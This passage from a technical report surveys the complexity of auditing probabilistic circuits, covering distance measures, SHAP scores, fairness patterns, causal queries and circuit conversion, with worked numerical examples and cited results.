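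1. For each assignment to the variables so far, record its probability under every component of both mixtures.
2. Replace the full set of assignments with a small weighted sample.
3. Extend each assignment in the sample with every value of the next variable, and repeat.

The sample has to remain accurate for any values of the later variables. These values affect the difference p(x) − q(x) only through the weights in a weighted sum of the recorded probabilities, so the algorithm chooses a sample that approximately preserves the total absolute value of every possible weighted sum. This is possible because many assignments carry similar information. For example, if two assignments have proportional recorded probabilities, one of them with a larger weight can replace both without error.

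On circuits, the algorithm works up the v-tree and records the values of all nodes that cover the same variables. A sum node only combines recorded values, so it adds no error. At a product node, the algorithm pairs the samples from the two children and reduces the result again.

The running time is polynomial, but the guarantee may require very large samples. Suppose each circuit has up to 100 nodes over any one set of variables and the v-tree has 99 splits. For a 10% error and a 1% failure probability, the sample size bound is about five billion assignments per split, even without constant factors. The algorithm may then have to consider every pair of assignments from two such samples. The simple sampling estimate is more practical for a routine audit.

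Two hidden Markov models over strings of the same fixed length can share a tree of splits, because both circuits can split off one position at a time. Earlier work reviewed by Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues shows that if the strings have unlimited length, no algorithm can always decide whether the distance exceeds a given threshold. *On Approximating Total Variation Distance* (2022) proves that even relative approximation of the distance is NP-hard for sparse Bayesian networks.

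### Wasserstein distance

Total variation ignores how different two states are. By this measure, a model that shifts some patients' temperatures by 0.1 degrees can be as far from the original as one that shifts them by three degrees. The Wasserstein distance accounts for the size of the shift by measuring the least movement of probability between states that turns one distribution into the other. With order 1, movement is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. Higher orders give long moves more weight, and order infinity counts only the longest move.

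When the example is compared with the independent distribution, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have 0.204 too much probability, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) each have 0.204 too little. Each transfer changes one variable, so the order-1 distance is 2 × 0.204 × 1 = 0.408.

Ciotinga and Choi prove that the version of order infinity is coNP-hard, using the same decision-diagram problem that makes determinism hard to check. Their theorem covers deterministic, structured decomposable circuits, but they do not show that the problem remains hard when the circuits are compatible with each other. They leave open whether it is hard for other fixed orders, such as 1 and 2.

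As a substitute, they propose the *circuit Wasserstein distance*, which considers only transport plans that follow the structure of the two circuits. It requires compatibility but not determinism. The algorithm works upwards through pairs of nodes:

- For two leaves, it computes the ordinary Wasserstein distance between their distributions.
- For two product nodes, it adds the costs for the matching children.
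- For two sum nodes, it finds the cheapest way to match the children's weights, given the cost of each pair. This is a small linear program.

If the number of children per sum node is bounded, the total time is at most proportional to the product of the circuits' sizes. The result can exceed the true Wasserstein distance but is never less than it, because the best plan that follows the structure may not be the best overall.

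In the example, we match all three components with the single product that represents the independent distribution. The distance moved per unit of probability is |1 − 0.4| + |0 − 0.51| = 1.11 for A, 0.79 for B and 0.69 for C. The weighted total is 0.4 × 1.11 + 0.3 × 0.79 + 0.3 × 0.69 = 0.888, more than twice the true distance. With binary variables, every move covers a distance of at least 1, so this total is also an upper bound on the total variation distance.

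The bound was more useful for ranking in Ciotinga and Choi's experiments. On random circuits small enough for an exact calculation, its correlation with the true order-1 distance averaged 0.90, compared with 0.29 for a common approximation based on samples from the two circuits. The method took less than five seconds per pair on larger circuits learned from images of handwritten digits, each with 784 variables and more than 11,000 edges.

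However, a large value does not prove that the distributions differ. Suppose one circuit represents a fair coin with a single leaf, and another represents it as an equal mixture of "always heads" and "always tails". The distributions are identical, but the single leaf is at distance 0.5 from each component of the mixture, so the circuit Wasserstein distance is 0.5. An auditor can use a small value to show that a retrained model has stayed close to the old one, but should check a large value with another method, such as the sampling test for identical distributions.

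## Combining a circuit with a classifier, a constraint or an intervention

Many audit questions pair a circuit with a different kind of object, such as a classifier. A hospital might use a circuit to model its patients and a separate classifier to decide who gets a scan. An auditor could then ask what the classifier predicts on average, which inputs account for one prediction, or what would happen if doctors changed a treatment. These questions can be hard even when both objects are very simple.

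### The average prediction of a second model

The expected prediction of a model f under a circuit p is the sum of p(x) f(x) over all states x. If a test result is missing, the expected prediction is the average prediction over the result's possible values. An auditor can also use expected predictions to compare the average predictions for two groups.

Linear models are the easiest case. If f adds a fixed amount for each variable that equals 1, its expected prediction is the same sum with each variable replaced by its marginal probability. Any smooth and decomposable circuit supplies those marginals.

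*On Tractable Computation of Expected Predictions* (Khosravi, Choi and colleagues, 2019) extends this to regression circuits. A regression circuit is a deterministic logical circuit with a number attached to each input of each "or" gate, and its prediction is the sum of the numbers on the active inputs. For example, a small circuit might predict a patient's cost as 100 if X1 = 1. If X1 = 0, it predicts 20, plus another 50 if X2 = 1.

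In the three-component example, component A has an expected cost of 100, B has 20 + 0.9 × 50 = 65, and C has 60. The overall expected cost is 0.4 × 100 + 0.3 × 65 + 0.3 × 60 = 77.5. The general algorithm works upwards through pairs of nodes, one from each circuit, and takes time at most proportional to the product of the circuits' sizes. It can also compute the average of f², which is 6,535 here and gives a standard deviation of about 23. Of the two circuits, only the regression circuit must be deterministic.

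Both circuits must follow the same v-tree, the tree of splits described in the last section, because the problem is #P-hard when their v-trees differ. Applying a logistic function to the regression circuit's output turns it into a classifier, and the problem is then NP-hard even with a shared v-tree.

### Why logistic regression is hard even with fair coins

Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs and converts the total s into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that computing the model's expected prediction is #P-hard even if every input is an independent fair coin flip.

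The proof encodes the problem of counting the ways to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. For the list 1, 2, 3, each group must add up to 3. Each coin determines whether its number belongs to the first group, and the classifier's total is set to 20 × (sum of the first group − 3.5). The prediction is then almost exactly 1 if the sum is 4 or more and almost exactly 0 if it is 3 or less.

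Three of the eight possible groups have a sum above 3, so the expected prediction is about 3/8. Replacing a group with the numbers it leaves out turns a sum above 3 into one below 3, and vice versa, so another three groups have a sum below 3. The remaining two, {3} and {1, 2}, are the solutions. An algorithm that computed expected predictions quickly could therefore count the solutions for any list.

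The proof requires an extremely precise answer, because one solution among 2^n groups changes the average very little. An auditor who can accept an error of 0.01 can draw states from the circuit and average the classifier's predictions. Since each prediction lies between 0 and 1, about 26,500 draws keep the probability of a larger error to 1%, as with total variation distance.

Khosravi and colleagues instead approximate the logistic function by a polynomial and use the exact averages of the powers of the score. The simplest version expands around the mean score and applies the logistic function to that mean, which can be far off if the scores vary widely. If 90% of patients have a score of 2 and 10% have a score of −18, the mean is 0 and the approximation gives 0.5, but the true average prediction is 0.79.

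In experiments with missing inputs, exact expected predictions on four regression datasets were more accurate overall than predictions made after filling the gaps with means, medians or the most likely values. The simple approximation also outperformed these methods on two image datasets.

They then imitated an audit using a circuit and a regression model, both learned from US health insurance data. The expected annual cost was 31,355 for smokers and 8,741 for non-smokers, and 14,170 for women and 13,196 for men. For women who smoke and have one child, the average was 30,974 in the southeast (standard deviation 11,229) and 27,250 in the southwest (standard deviation 7,717).

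Only four people in the data matched the first description, and three matched the second. The circuit generalises from other people to answer such narrow questions, so its answers, though exact for the model, may be poor estimates for the population. A difference between two groups doesn't show that the model uses group membership, because the groups may differ in other inputs.

### Dividing the credit for one prediction

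SHAP scores explain a single prediction by giving each input a share of the difference between that prediction and the average. They adapt the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Let v(S) be the expected prediction when only the inputs in a set S are known. The score of input i is its average effect on this expectation when we reveal the n inputs in random order:

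SHAP(i) = Σ_S |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

S runs over all sets of inputs that do not contain i. In the cost example, suppose we want to explain the prediction of 70 for the state (0, 1). The average cost is 77.5. It is 62.5 given only X1 = 0, and 70 given only X2 = 1. The score of X1 is ((62.5 − 77.5) + (70 − 70)) / 2 = −7.5, and the score of X2 is ((70 − 77.5) + (70 − 62.5)) / 2 = 0.

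X2 gets no credit even though X2 = 1 adds 50 to the cost. When revealed first, X2 = 1 lowers the expected cost by ruling out the expensive case X1 = 1. When revealed second, it raises the expected cost by the same amount. Other ways of filling in the unknown inputs give different scores:

| Source of the unknown inputs | Average prediction | Score of X1 = 0 | Score of X2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The circuit, given the known inputs | 77.5 | −7.5 | 0 |
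| Independent inputs with the same marginals | 67.3 | −16.9 | 19.6 |
| The circuit, ignoring the known inputs | 77.5 | −22.0 | 14.5 |

The third row is "interventional" SHAP. It combines X2 = 1 with X1 = 1, a state to which the circuit assigns probability zero. An audit report that gives SHAP scores should therefore specify the SHAP version.

### When SHAP scores are easy to compute

If the inputs are independent, computing SHAP scores is exactly as hard as computing expected predictions. Reducing expected predictions to SHAP scores is the simple direction, because the scores always add up to the prediction minus the expected prediction.

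For the other direction, Van den Broeck and colleagues change the input distribution. With probability z / (1 + z), each input takes the value it has in the case being explained, and otherwise it follows its usual distribution. The expected prediction times (1 + z)^n is then a polynomial in z whose coefficient for z^k is the sum of v(S) over all sets S of k inputs. Computing the expectation for n + 1 values of z gives enough linear equations to find every coefficient. These sums are enough because the SHAP formula weights sets only by their size.

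With independent inputs, SHAP scores can therefore be computed in polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees, random forests, and deterministic and decomposable logical circuits. They are #P-hard to compute for logistic regression and for neural networks with logistic activation functions.

*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) gives a direct algorithm for the logical circuits and shows that it needs both determinism and decomposability. If either is dropped, the problem is #P-hard, even if every input is a fair coin flip.

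They also study formulas in disjunctive normal form, such as "(x1 and x2) or (x2 and x3)". A randomised algorithm can efficiently approximate the number of solutions of such a formula to within any chosen percentage, but under standard assumptions no such algorithm exists for its SHAP scores. Even deciding which of two inputs has the higher score is intractable in general.

### Why a circuit's own distribution makes SHAP hard

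Computing SHAP scores can be hard when the inputs depend on each other, even if the model just returns one of them. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove this for naive Bayes distributions, using a model that returns the class variable, X0, and explaining its output when every input is 1.

Revealing X0 always makes the expected output 1. The score of X0 is therefore 1 minus the average probability that X0 = 1 given the inputs revealed before it. The proof uses a distribution in which this probability is almost 1 if the numbers attached to those inputs add up to more than half the total, and almost 0 otherwise.

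The score is about 7/12 for the list 1, 2, 3, which can be split into two parts with equal sums, and about 1/2 for the list 1, 1, 4, which can't. Every such split raises the score above 1/2, so even deciding whether a SHAP score exceeds a threshold is NP-hard.

Every conditional probability in this example is easy to compute, but SHAP averages over 2^n sets of inputs. A circuit for a naive Bayes model that includes its class variable is smooth, decomposable, deterministic and structured decomposable, so these properties are not enough to make SHAP tractable under a circuit's own distribution.

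Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that SHAP is #P-hard even when the distribution is the training data, although an ordinary average then takes only a single pass through the data. They also show that TreeSHAP, a popular fast algorithm for decision trees, does not compute the scores as originally defined. In their example, two of the three records with X2 = 0 have X1 = 0, so the correct weights for the two values of X1 are 2/3 and 1/3. TreeSHAP uses 1/2 and 1/2 because it takes the weights from all the records that reach a branch and ignores what X2 implies about X1.

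SHAP is easier to compute under some dependent distributions. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2024) prove in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* that SHAP is tractable for decision trees and some other models under Markovian distributions. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) gives polynomial-time algorithms for interventional SHAP on various types of predictor under hidden Markov models. Interventional SHAP avoids the difficulty in the naive Bayes example because fixing the other inputs by intervention does not change the expected value of X0.

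An auditor can also estimate the original scores by sampling. For input i, each trial puts the inputs in a random order and draws two complete states from the circuit, one given the inputs before i and one given those inputs and i. The average difference between the predictions for the two states estimates i's score. For predictions between 0 and 1, about 106,000 trials give an error of at most 0.01 with 99% confidence. That may not be accurate enough to rank two inputs with nearly equal scores.

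### The most likely state under a limit

Suppose a hospital has a circuit p for its own patients and a circuit q that a vendor trained elsewhere. An auditor may want to find the most common type of patient in the hospital to which q assigns a low probability. This means maximising p(x) over the states x for which q(x) is at most some limit. Such a limit may have no small circuit, unlike a condition such as "at least two danger signs are present".

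If all variables are independent in both models, this is a form of the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Changing a variable from 0 to 1 corresponds to packing an item. It multiplies p(x) by the variable's odds under p and q(x) by its odds under q. The logarithms of these odds are the item's value and weight, respectively.

If three items have values 4, 3 and 2 and weights 3, 2 and 2, and the weight limit is 4, then the odds of the three variables are 2^4, 2^3 and 2^2 under p, and 2^3, 2^2 and 2^2 under q. The limit on q(x) is 16/225.

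| State | Value | Weight | p(x) | q(x) | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1/765 | 1/225 | Yes |
| (1, 0, 0) | 4 | 3 | 16/765 | 8/225 | Yes |
| (0, 1, 0) | 3 | 2 | 8/765 | 4/225 | Yes |
| (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 4/765 | 4/225 | Yes |
| (0, 1, 1) | 5 | 4 | 32/765 | 16/225 | Yes |
| (1, 0, 1) | 6 | 5 | 64/765 | 32/225 | No |
| (1, 1, 0) | 7 | 5 | 128/765 | 32/225 | No |
| (1, 1, 1) | 9 | 7 | 512/765 | 128/225 | No |

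The answer is (0, 1, 1). Choosing the most valuable item first would leave no room for the others and give (1, 0, 0), which is half as probable under p as (0, 1, 1). Without the limit, one could choose the best value of each variable separately, but the limit makes each choice depend on the others.

The problem stays NP-hard even if p and q are the same model and all its variables are independent. For the three coins with odds 2, 3 and 6 from the last section, each outcome has probability 1/84 times a product of some of these numbers. If the limit is 6/84, the most likely allowed outcome has probability exactly 6/84, because some of the numbers have the product 6. If the limit is 5/84, it has probability 3/84, because none of the products is 5. A fast algorithm for the constrained problem would therefore decide whether some of the numbers in a list have a given product, which is an NP-complete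 problem.

The same example shows that it is NP-hard to find the state whose probability is closest to a given value. Rouhani, Rahman and Gogate studied this "nearest assignment problem" in 2018. Circuits for independent variables have every structural property in this report, so none of these properties can make either problem easy.

Good approximations are still possible. For independent variables, one can round the weights to a coarse grid and use the standard dynamic programming algorithm for knapsack problems. Rounding up gives a state that is guaranteed to stay within the limit, and rounding down gives an upper bound on the best value.

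For more general circuits, an upper bound follows from the fact that the limit L divided by q(x) is at least 1 for every allowed state:

p(x) ≤ max_x p(x) × (L / q(x))^λ, for any λ ≥ 0

If p and q are deterministic and compatible and q is never zero, max-product computes the right-hand side exactly. In the example, λ = 1 gives 64/765, twice the true maximum. Other values of λ may give a tighter bound.

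### Searching for groups that a model treats unfairly

A fairness audit may have to search over many groups. In *Certifying Fairness of Probabilistic Circuits*, Selvam, Van den Broeck and Choi (2022) consider circuits that include a decision, such as a loan approval, along with the applicant's features. The circuit can estimate the probability of approval from only some of the features. They ask how much this probability changes if the applicant also discloses a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender.

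Let y be the features already known, x the newly disclosed sensitive attributes, and d the favourable decision. The pair (x, y) is a *discrimination pattern* if

|P(d | x, y) − P(d | y)| > δ

for a chosen threshold δ. A model is δ-fair if it has no such patterns. Checking one pattern requires only four marginals, but the number of possible patterns grows exponentially. With n binary features, s of them sensitive, there are (5^s − 3^s) × 3^(n−s) candidates. For 20 features with three sensitive ones, that is about 12.7 billion. At the speed assumed in the table of marginal queries, a million-edge circuit would take about 1.6 years to check them all.

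Checking only the simplest patterns can miss others. Suppose an applicant has one sensitive and one ordinary feature, which are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the bank approves the loan exactly when they differ. Disclosing the sensitive feature alone leaves the probability of approval at 0.5. If the bank already knows the other feature, the same disclosure changes the probability to 0 or 1.

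Selvam and colleagues demonstrate this problem on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. They trained circuits on the original data and on versions that an existing method had repaired to different degrees. The parity gap in the table measures how much the rate of favourable decisions differs between groups.

| Degree of repair | Parity gap | Patterns above 0.05 | Patterns above 0.1 | Highest score |
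|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.183 | 3,866 | 1,761 | 0.372 |
| 0.5 | 0.061 | 1,320 | 311 | 0.208 |
| 0.9 | 0.016 | 488 | 11 | 0.112 |
| 0.95 | 0.019 | 659 | 64 | 0.225 |
| 1 | 0.022 | 578 | 34 | 0.123 |

Repair nearly removed the parity gap, but hundreds of patterns remained. Raising the degree of repair from 0.9 to 0.95 doubled the highest score, so more repair did not always help.

The exact algorithm either finds every pattern or proves that none exists. On three benchmark datasets, it visited only a fraction of the possible patterns. The paper also gives a sampling method that finds many patterns much faster but cannot prove that a model has none. Sampling alone can therefore show that a model is unfair but cannot certify it as fair.

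Since a list of thousands of patterns is hard to use, Selvam and colleagues propose three kinds of summary:

- **Minimal patterns** remain discriminatory whatever other features the person discloses, but stop being so if one removes any part of the pattern. In another model trained on COMPAS, one such pattern, for unmarried people with a low-medium supervision level, represented 512 of the 1,164 patterns above 0.1.
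- **Maximal patterns** disappear as soon as the person discloses any further feature. None of that model's 74 maximal patterns above 0.05 included the supervision level, which suggests that knowing it often removes the unfairness.
- **Pareto optimal patterns** are those for which no other pattern is at least as common and at least as discriminatory. There were 28 of these above 0.1.

The third summary matters because a pattern with a high score may describe almost nobody.

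### Predicting the effect of an intervention

The insurance example compared people who already belonged to different groups, whereas a causal question is about what would happen if we changed something. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Severe patients recover with probability 0.5 if treated and 0.4 if not, and mild patients with probability 0.9 if treated and 0.8 if not.

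Only 58% of treated patients recover, compared with 72% of untreated patients, because doctors mostly treat the sickest people. But the treatment helps both sicker and less sick patients. If doctors treated everyone, 70% would recover, compared with 60% if they treated no one.

The *back-door formula* makes this correction:

p(y | do(x)) = Σ_z p(z) p(y | x, z)

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome, and z is the values of a set of variables Z that account for all the common causes of the treatment and the outcome, such as severity. The notation do(x) means that someone sets the treatment to x. Confirming that Z is the right set requires knowledge of the causes, which a circuit does not provide.

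We can write the formula as a chain of operations on a circuit:

1. Sum out variables to get p(x, y, z), p(x, z) and p(z).
2. Take the reciprocal of p(x, z).
3. Multiply the reciprocal by p(x, y, z) and p(z).
4. Sum out Z.

Computing the reciprocal requires a deterministic circuit, but summing out y can destroy determinism. Wang and Kwiatkowska show that the formula is #P-hard to compute even on structured decomposable and deterministic circuits. In their proof, two simple products represent the cases "y" and "not y". Dividing one product by the sum of both gives p(y | x, z) the form of a logistic regression in z. The last step therefore computes the expected prediction of a logistic regression, which is hard even with fair coins.

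The formula is tractable if the circuit is structured decomposable and Q-deterministic for the treatment and Z together, because the circuit for p(x, z) is then deterministic. Wang and Kwiatkowska derive this by working backwards through the chain, using rules that extend those of Vergari and colleagues to queries that sum out variables partway through. The same rules imply that the last section's conditions for mutual information conflict, because a circuit that meets them cannot mix alternatives at its root without making some states impossible.

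They tested the back-door method on data from five known Bayesian networks, with 1,000 samples each, and compared it with counting matching cases in the data:

| Network | Variables in Z | Error with circuit | Error with counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 4 | 0.269 | 0.014 |
| Sachs | 4 | 0.180 | 0.022 |
| Child | 13 | 0.080 | 0.135 |
| Win95pts | 59 | 0.004 | 0.051 |
| Andes | 202 | 0.038 | 0.098 |

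Counting works well when Z is small but runs out of matching cases when Z is large. The circuit's computation is exact, so its large error on Asia comes from the learned distribution.

A developer has to choose Z before training to guarantee the required Q-determinism. If the circuit lacks it, an auditor can list all values of Z when there are few. When there are many, the auditor can sample instead, because the formula is an average of p(y | x, z) over z drawn from p(z). About 26,500 draws again give an error of at most 0.01 with 99% confidence. Each draw needs only two marginals to compute p(y | x, z), provided that the treatment x has nonzero probability for every z.

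### Queries that mix maximising and summing

*A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits* (Wang, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2024) extends the chain-of-operations method to queries that also maximise or apply logical operations. It uses semirings, which are number systems with their own versions of addition and multiplication. "Addition" can mean ordinary addition in one semiring and taking the maximum in another. Marginal MAP sums out variables in the first semiring, then maximises in the second.

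Moving between semirings leaves every number in a circuit unchanged but can still give a wrong answer. For example, max-product replaces addition with maximum at the sum nodes, which can give the wrong result when their components overlap. This is why marginal MAP needs Q-determinism.

This analysis exposed an error in earlier work by Kiesel, Totis and Kimmig, who stated in 2022 that determinism and a certain ordering of the variables were enough to make all two-stage queries of this kind tractable. Wang and colleagues give a counterexample with the formula "(x and y) or (x and not y)". If we choose x to maximise the number of values of y that make the formula true, the maximum is 2, but the earlier algorithm returns 1. They prove that the general problem is #P-hard under the earlier conditions and becomes tractable if the circuit is also Q-deterministic for the variables in the outer stage.

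They also improve the results for causal queries. If two circuits have matching sum nodes whose children never overlap, multiplying the circuits requires pairing each child only with its counterpart. The product is about as large as one input circuit, and the inputs need not be structured decomposable. The table shows the conditions for causal queries on smooth and decomposable circuits.

| Query | Required Q-determinism | Structured decomposable | Time |
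|---|---|---|---|
| Back-door | Treatment and Z together | Yes | Quadratic |
| Back-door | Z alone, and treatment and Z together | No | Linear |
| Front-door | Treatment alone, and treatment and mediator together | Yes | Quadratic |

The front-door formula applies when the common causes are unmeasured but the treatment acts only through a measured mediator, such as the level of a drug in the blood. Wang and Kwiatkowska had given a cubic upper bound on the time this query takes.

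The framework also covers the earlier question of which combination of drugs makes a bad reaction most probable. This query, called "reverse MAP", takes linear time if the circuit is Q-deterministic for the drugs.

Another query in the framework is the *same-decision probability*, the chance that a decision would stay the same after further observations. Suppose a doctor treats a patient if the probability of X2 = 1 is at least 0.5. That probability is 0.51 in the three-component example, so the doctor treats the patient. If a test then revealed the component, the probability would become 0 for A, 0.9 for B or 0.8 for C. The doctor would still treat the patient for B and C, so the same-decision probability is 0.6.

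This query requires determinism, Q-determinism for the variables still to be observed, and a restriction on how product nodes separate those variables from the others. The restriction is necessary for this method because comparing each factor with 0.5 separately does not determine whether their product exceeds 0.5.

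## Changing the circuit so that a hard query becomes easy

When a circuit lacks the property that a query needs, the developer can train a new circuit that has it, convert the old circuit exactly, or approximate the old circuit with one that has the property. The newly trained circuit may fit the data less well, the exact conversion may be exponentially larger, and the approximation may give the wrong answer to the query it was built for.

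### Conversions that work

Components B and C of the three-component example both fix X1 = 0 and differ only in their leaves for X2. A common factor can move outside a sum, so their joint contribution to the root is

0.3 B + 0.3 C = 0.6 × [X1 = 0] × (0.5 b + 0.5 c)

where b and c are the two leaves for X2. A mixture of two leaves over one variable is just another leaf, here with P(X2 = 1) = 0.85. The result is the deterministic circuit from the discussion of max-product, on which one pass finds the most likely state, (0, 1), with probability 0.51.

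This merger is exact whenever two components differ in a single leaf. If they differ in more, the developer can branch on the variables one at a time. For example, an equal mixture of two components might have 100 binary variables, each of which is 1 with probability 0.9 in one component and 0.1 in the other. At each step, only the number of 1s so far affects the probabilities of the remaining variables, so branches with the same count can share a node, and a deterministic circuit needs only 5,050 decision nodes. But if every variable has its own pair of probabilities, it also matters which variables were 1, and the same method may need 2^99 nodes for the last variable alone. Splitting on query variables, as some exact solvers do, has the same worst case.

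Keeping determinism is easier than restoring it. Wang and colleagues prove that the product of two compatible circuits is Q-deterministic if both circuits are Q-deterministic for the same set Q. A developer can therefore multiply a deterministic model by a compatible, deterministic circuit for a logical condition and keep determinism, but averaging two versions of the model usually destroys it.

### Why there is no general conversion

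A polynomial-time procedure that made any sum-product network deterministic would also let us solve MAP in polynomial time, because max-product solves MAP exactly on deterministic networks. No such procedure exists unless P equals NP.

The problem is hard even when the circuit has only just lost its determinism. Shen, Choi and Darwiche, in *Tractable Operations for Arithmetic Circuits of Probabilistic Models*, prove that it is NP-hard to sum one variable out of a deterministic, decomposable circuit if the result must have both properties too. The decision diagrams from the discussion of checking determinism show why:

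1. Take two diagrams that test the same variables in different orders, and turn each into a circuit that equals 1 on the assignments it accepts and 0 elsewhere.
2. Join them under a sum node, with a new variable that selects one of them. The whole circuit is deterministic.
3. Sum out the new variable. The value at each assignment is now the number of diagrams that accept it.
4. If the result were deterministic, max-product would reveal whether any assignment has the value 2, and so whether any assignment satisfies both diagrams. Deciding this is NP-hard.

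This shows that a small deterministic circuit may be hard to find, but one could still exist. Shen and colleagues prove a stronger result for probabilistic sentential decision diagrams. Some of these diagrams have a size proportional to the number of variables, but after one variable is summed out, every diagram that represents the resulting distribution is exponentially large, whichever v-tree it follows.

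Choi and Darwiche prove a similar result for deterministic circuits in general, using a function named after Martin Sauerhoff. Its input is an n × n grid of binary variables. A row or column is "good" if its number of 1s is divisible by 3. The function is true if the number of good rows, the number of good columns, or both are odd.

A decision diagram can check the rows by reading the grid row by row. It needs to track only the current row's count modulo 3 and whether the number of good rows so far is odd. That makes six combinations, so about 15,000 nodes are enough for a 50 × 50 grid. A second diagram checks the columns the same way, and a sum node joins the two. Only this sum node violates determinism, because many grids pass both checks.

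A diagram that reads row by row would have to store a separate count for every column to check the columns, and these counts have 3^50 combinations, or about 10^24. Other deterministic circuits also grow exponentially. A deterministic probabilistic circuit that is non-zero on exactly the right grids would give a deterministic logical circuit of about the same size for Sauerhoff's function, and earlier work had shown that every such logical circuit is exponentially large in n.

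### Going back to the original model

If the developer compiled the circuit from a Bayesian network or a similar model, the compiler may also be able to solve MAP on that model. Choi and Darwiche show that a compiler that produces smooth and decomposable circuits can do this with only polynomial extra work. To decide whether any state has a probability above k, the developer writes a formula that is true of exactly the states above k and uses the compiler to count its solutions. However, each query needs a new compilation, and a circuit learned from data has no original model.

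Developers can also recompile the model into a circuit with more structure, but whether this is practical depends on the model. Shen and colleagues tried it on networks from a 2014 inference competition, allowing 30 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory for each. On three grid-shaped networks, a standard compiler produced deterministic circuits with 81 to 83 million edges in less than five minutes, but their method could not produce a sentential decision diagram, which is structured decomposable as well as deterministic, within the limits. On all but five of the Promedus networks, the sentential decision diagrams were smaller than the standard circuits.

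### Does a small error make conversion easier?

Allowing a small error in the conversion does not remove the exponential growth, as Leland and Choi (2025) prove in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits*. This matters because an auditor may not need an exact conversion, since the circuit already only approximates the real world. Leland and Choi turn the two diagrams for Sauerhoff's function into a decomposable circuit of size O(n²), meaning at most proportional to n². They then prove that every deterministic and decomposable circuit within a total variation distance of about 1/16 of this circuit has a size exponential in n.

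The published proof has a gap. It converts the approximating circuit into a logical one by deleting each edge whose most likely state has a probability below a threshold, on the assumption that this removes every state below the threshold. But each edge of an unlikely state can also belong to a likelier state. Suppose three independent variables each equal 1 with probability 0.9, which makes the proof's threshold 1/16. A state with two 0s has probability 0.009, but each of its edges also belongs to a state with probability at least 0.081, so the procedure deletes nothing. The theorem may still be true, but this step needs a different argument. The exponential gap for exact conversion does not depend on it.

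Leland and Choi's other hardness result has a short and complete proof. It concerns targets that are not yet circuits, such as logical formulas or models whose probabilities are known only up to a constant factor. Given a formula, they add a variable Y and define a uniform distribution over these states:

- every solution of the formula, with Y = 1
- one extra state, with Y = 0 and all other variables equal to 1

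If the formula has no solution, Y = 1 has probability 0. If it has s solutions, Y = 1 has probability s/(s + 1), which is at least 1/2. For example, "x1 and (x2 or x3)" has three solutions, so the probability is 3/4. Any model whose total variation distance from this distribution is less than 1/4 must give Y = 1 a probability below 1/4 if the formula has no solution and above 1/4 if it has any. Computing that one marginal then shows whether the formula has a solution, so finding such a model is NP-hard.

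The proof assumes only that the approximating model's marginals are easy to compute, so it covers more than circuits. By Pinsker's inequality, it also applies to approximations with a KL divergence below 1/8. The result limits developers who want to replace an opaque model with a circuit so that they can audit it, but not those converting sum-product networks, whose marginals are already easy to compute.

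### What a small distance guarantees

Suppose a developer has nevertheless found a deterministic circuit Q close to the original circuit P. In a later version of their paper, *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models*, Leland and Choi determine which answers from Q can be used in place of answers from P. The table applies their results to a total variation distance below 0.01 between P and Q, and gives a more precise bound for conditional probabilities.

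| Quantity | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Any marginal | Differs by less than 0.01 |
| Highest joint probability of any state with the evidence | Differs by less than 0.01 |
| Any conditional probability | Differs by less than 0.01 divided by the probability of the evidence |
| Ratio of P's probability to Q's, for one event | None if the event has a probability below 0.01 |

Conditional probabilities are less safe because dividing by the probability of rare evidence magnifies the error. Suppose a rare symptom has probability 0.002 in both circuits. In P, three quarters of the patients with this symptom have disease A and the rest have disease B, while in Q the proportions are reversed. If the circuits agree on everything else, their distance is only 0.001, but they give different diagnoses for every patient with the symptom. Leland and Choi write that the error for conditional probabilities can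 be "arbitrarily large", which must mean large relative to the distance, since no two probabilities differ by more than 1.

The guarantee for MAP is useful when the most likely state is fairly probable. If a regulator asks whether any state has a probability above 5%, and the highest probability under Q is 2%, the answer is no, because no state reaches 3% under P.

In a model with hundreds of variables, the most likely state may have a probability of 10^−20. An absolute error of 0.01 is then 10^18 times as large as that probability. The guarantee implies only that the highest probability is between zero and about 0.01, which an auditor could have guessed without Q.

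The most likely state is even easier to change. Suppose we move 10^−19 of P's probability to any chosen state, including one that P rules out. That state becomes the most likely one under the resulting circuit Q, although P and Q are only 10^−19 apart. No test with a realistic number of samples would detect the change.

Leland and Choi use an extreme example to show that two models can have close MAP probabilities in absolute terms and still be very different. If every state has a probability below 0.01 in both models, their highest probabilities differ by less than 0.01, even if no state is possible in both.

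When the most likely state under P has a low probability, only a bound on relative error ensures that the most likely state under Q is nearly as probable under P. If Q's probability for every state is within a factor of 1.1 of P's, then the most likely state under Q has a probability under P of at least 1/1.1², or about 83%, of P's maximum, however small that maximum is. This condition is much stronger than a small total variation distance. Leland and Choi show that if all marginals agree within a factor of 1 + ε, the total variation distance is at most ε/2, but the converse is false.

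The three-component example shows how a plausible approximation can fail. A developer could make the circuit deterministic by deleting C, which contributes less than B to the state (0, 1), and rescaling the weights of A and B to 4/7 and 3/7. The new circuit is within a distance of 0.171 of the original. Its most likely state is (1, 0), with probability 0.571, while the original's is (0, 1), with probability 0.51. The maximum probabilities of the two circuits differ by only 0.061, well within the guarantee, but their most likely states differ in both variables.

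### Changing how a circuit splits its variables

Some queries need compatibility, which a developer can sometimes create by conversion. *Restructuring Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* gives an algorithm that makes a structured decomposable circuit follow a different v-tree while representing the same distribution. This allows the developer to multiply it by another circuit, for example to compare two models that split their variables differently. The algorithm has three stages:

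1. Rewrite the circuit as a tree-shaped Bayesian network, with one hidden variable for each split. The hidden variable records which product node is in use.
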